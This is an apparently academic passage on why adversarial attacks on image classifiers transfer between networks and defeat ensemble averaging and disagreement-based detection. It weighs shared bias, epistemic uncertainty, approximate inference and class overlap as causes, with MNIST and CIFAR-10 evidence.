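The best existing training method comes within 0.2 points of the probabilistic limit on CIFAR-10. But this kind of robustness offers little protection against an attacker. Zhang and Sun show that, for the best classifier, it guarantees full robustness only within a smaller budget,

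$$\epsilon\,\big(1-(2\kappa)^{1/n}\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions. With $\kappa=0.1$, this is 55% of the original budget in two dimensions but only 0.05% of it for CIFAR-10. Random changes rarely find the bad tenth of a region, but an attack looks for it.

### Weaknesses that networks share

Many attacks transfer from one network to another, which suggests that attacks don't only exploit what the training data leave undetermined. If they did, separately trained networks would have different weaknesses, so an attack on one would usually fail on the others, and averaging their predictions would help a great deal.

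Even a small weakness shared by all the networks limits how much averaging can reduce the effect of an attack. In the earlier linear example, the 784 weights had magnitude 0.05 and random signs, and averaging 100 networks cut the score shift caused by FGSM from 3.92 to about 0.31. If each weight also has a component of magnitude 0.01 that is the same in every network, FGSM still shifts a single network's score by 3.92 on average. It shifts the average score of 100 networks by 0.79, and adding more networks cannot reduce this below 0.78.

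An attack along the shared part is also hard to detect. Suppose every network gives an image a score of 0.5 for the right class, and the attack lowers the scores by 0.78 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.14 between networks. About 98% of the networks then choose the wrong class, and the mutual information, which measures their disagreement, is around 0.002 nats out of a possible 0.69. Averaging the networks doesn't cancel the attack, and a detector based on disagreement gets almost no signal.

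Shared weaknesses may come from the data. In 2019 Ilyas and others argued that adversarial examples exploit features that predict the label well but are easy to change. They perturbed training images until a network assigned each one to a new class, then relabelled the images to match. The new labels looked wrong to a person, but a second network trained on these images still classified many ordinary test images correctly. The perturbations must have contained features that help classify real images. Networks trained on the same data would tend to learn the same features, which would explain why attacks transfer between them.

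The measurement $t$ in the fragile example is a feature of this kind. It is highly predictive, but a change of 0.05 makes it useless. Every extra training example is evidence for using $t$, so the posterior concentrates on models that do, which reduces epistemic uncertainty but leaves the classifier vulnerable.

Later work suggests that fragile features aren't the whole explanation and that vulnerability can also come from how networks learn. Ilyas and others found that networks trained on a synthetic dataset without such features were robust. But Richardson and Weiss found that networks trained on their symmetric datasets were vulnerable, even though the optimal classifier for those datasets doesn't need fragile features. They also cite a 2019 result by Nakkiran in which networks trained on a dataset without fragile features became vulnerable once the data were noisy.

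Some evidence also supports the epistemic account. When Doan and colleagues' ten diverse networks were tested, an attack on one left the others correct on most images, so the networks evidently had many weaknesses they did not share, at least at a small perturbation budget. The extent to which networks share weaknesses may therefore depend on how they are trained.

### Telling the causes apart

A successful attack on a Bayesian classifier can have at least four causes, and each should leave different evidence:

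| Cause | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Ignorance off the data | An attack on one posterior sample fails on most others, and labelled examples from the attacked region remove the weakness. |
| Shared inductive bias | Samples from an accurate posterior agree on the wrong label, but the optimal classifier, or a different kind of model trained on the same data, resists. |
| Approximate inference | An approximate posterior agrees on the wrong label, but a more accurate posterior with the same prior and likelihood does not. |
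| Overlap of classes | The optimal classifier changes its label too, and any classifier that resists loses clean accuracy. |

Inductive bias here means anything, such as the architecture or the prior, that makes a learning method prefer some functions over others that fit the data equally well. It is hard to separate from ignorance, because the prior also determines how much posterior samples disagree on inputs away from the data. The distinction still matters in practice because more samples can reduce a weakness that differs between networks, but only changing the model, prior or training data can remove one they share.

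Transfer tests need a small perturbation budget, because a large one may let an attack on one network change an image so much that other networks fail for unrelated reasons. The clearest test uses the smallest perturbation that fools the first network and compares it with random noise of the same size.

On MNIST, the evidence counts against class overlap as the cause. The closest training images of different classes are 0.737 apart in $L_\infty$, so changing each by up to 0.3 can't make two of them identical. Yet attacks with a budget of 0.3 cut the accuracy of the HMC network tested by Feng and colleagues to 0.57%. Uncertainty that appears as disagreement between posterior samples can't be the main cause either, since the attack fooled the averaged prediction of 100 samples. The remaining explanations are bias shared by the samples and approximate inference. The HMC run was short, and its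 uncertainty still detected attacks slightly better than chance, so better sampling might have revealed more disagreement between samples.

The experiment by Richardson and Weiss rules out class overlap as the cause, because the optimal classifier is robust, but they attacked only single networks. Their images vary by only 0.01 off the patches, so the data barely constrain how a network behaves there, and the weaknesses could differ from one network to the next. Running HMC on the symmetric digit datasets and attacking the averaged prediction would test whether they do. If the average were nearly as robust as the optimal classifier, the single networks' weakness would be mostly due to epistemic uncertainty. If long, well-mixed runs gave the same wrong labels, the cause would be shared bias. Repeating the attack on a variational posterior would show how much the approximation adds to the weakness.
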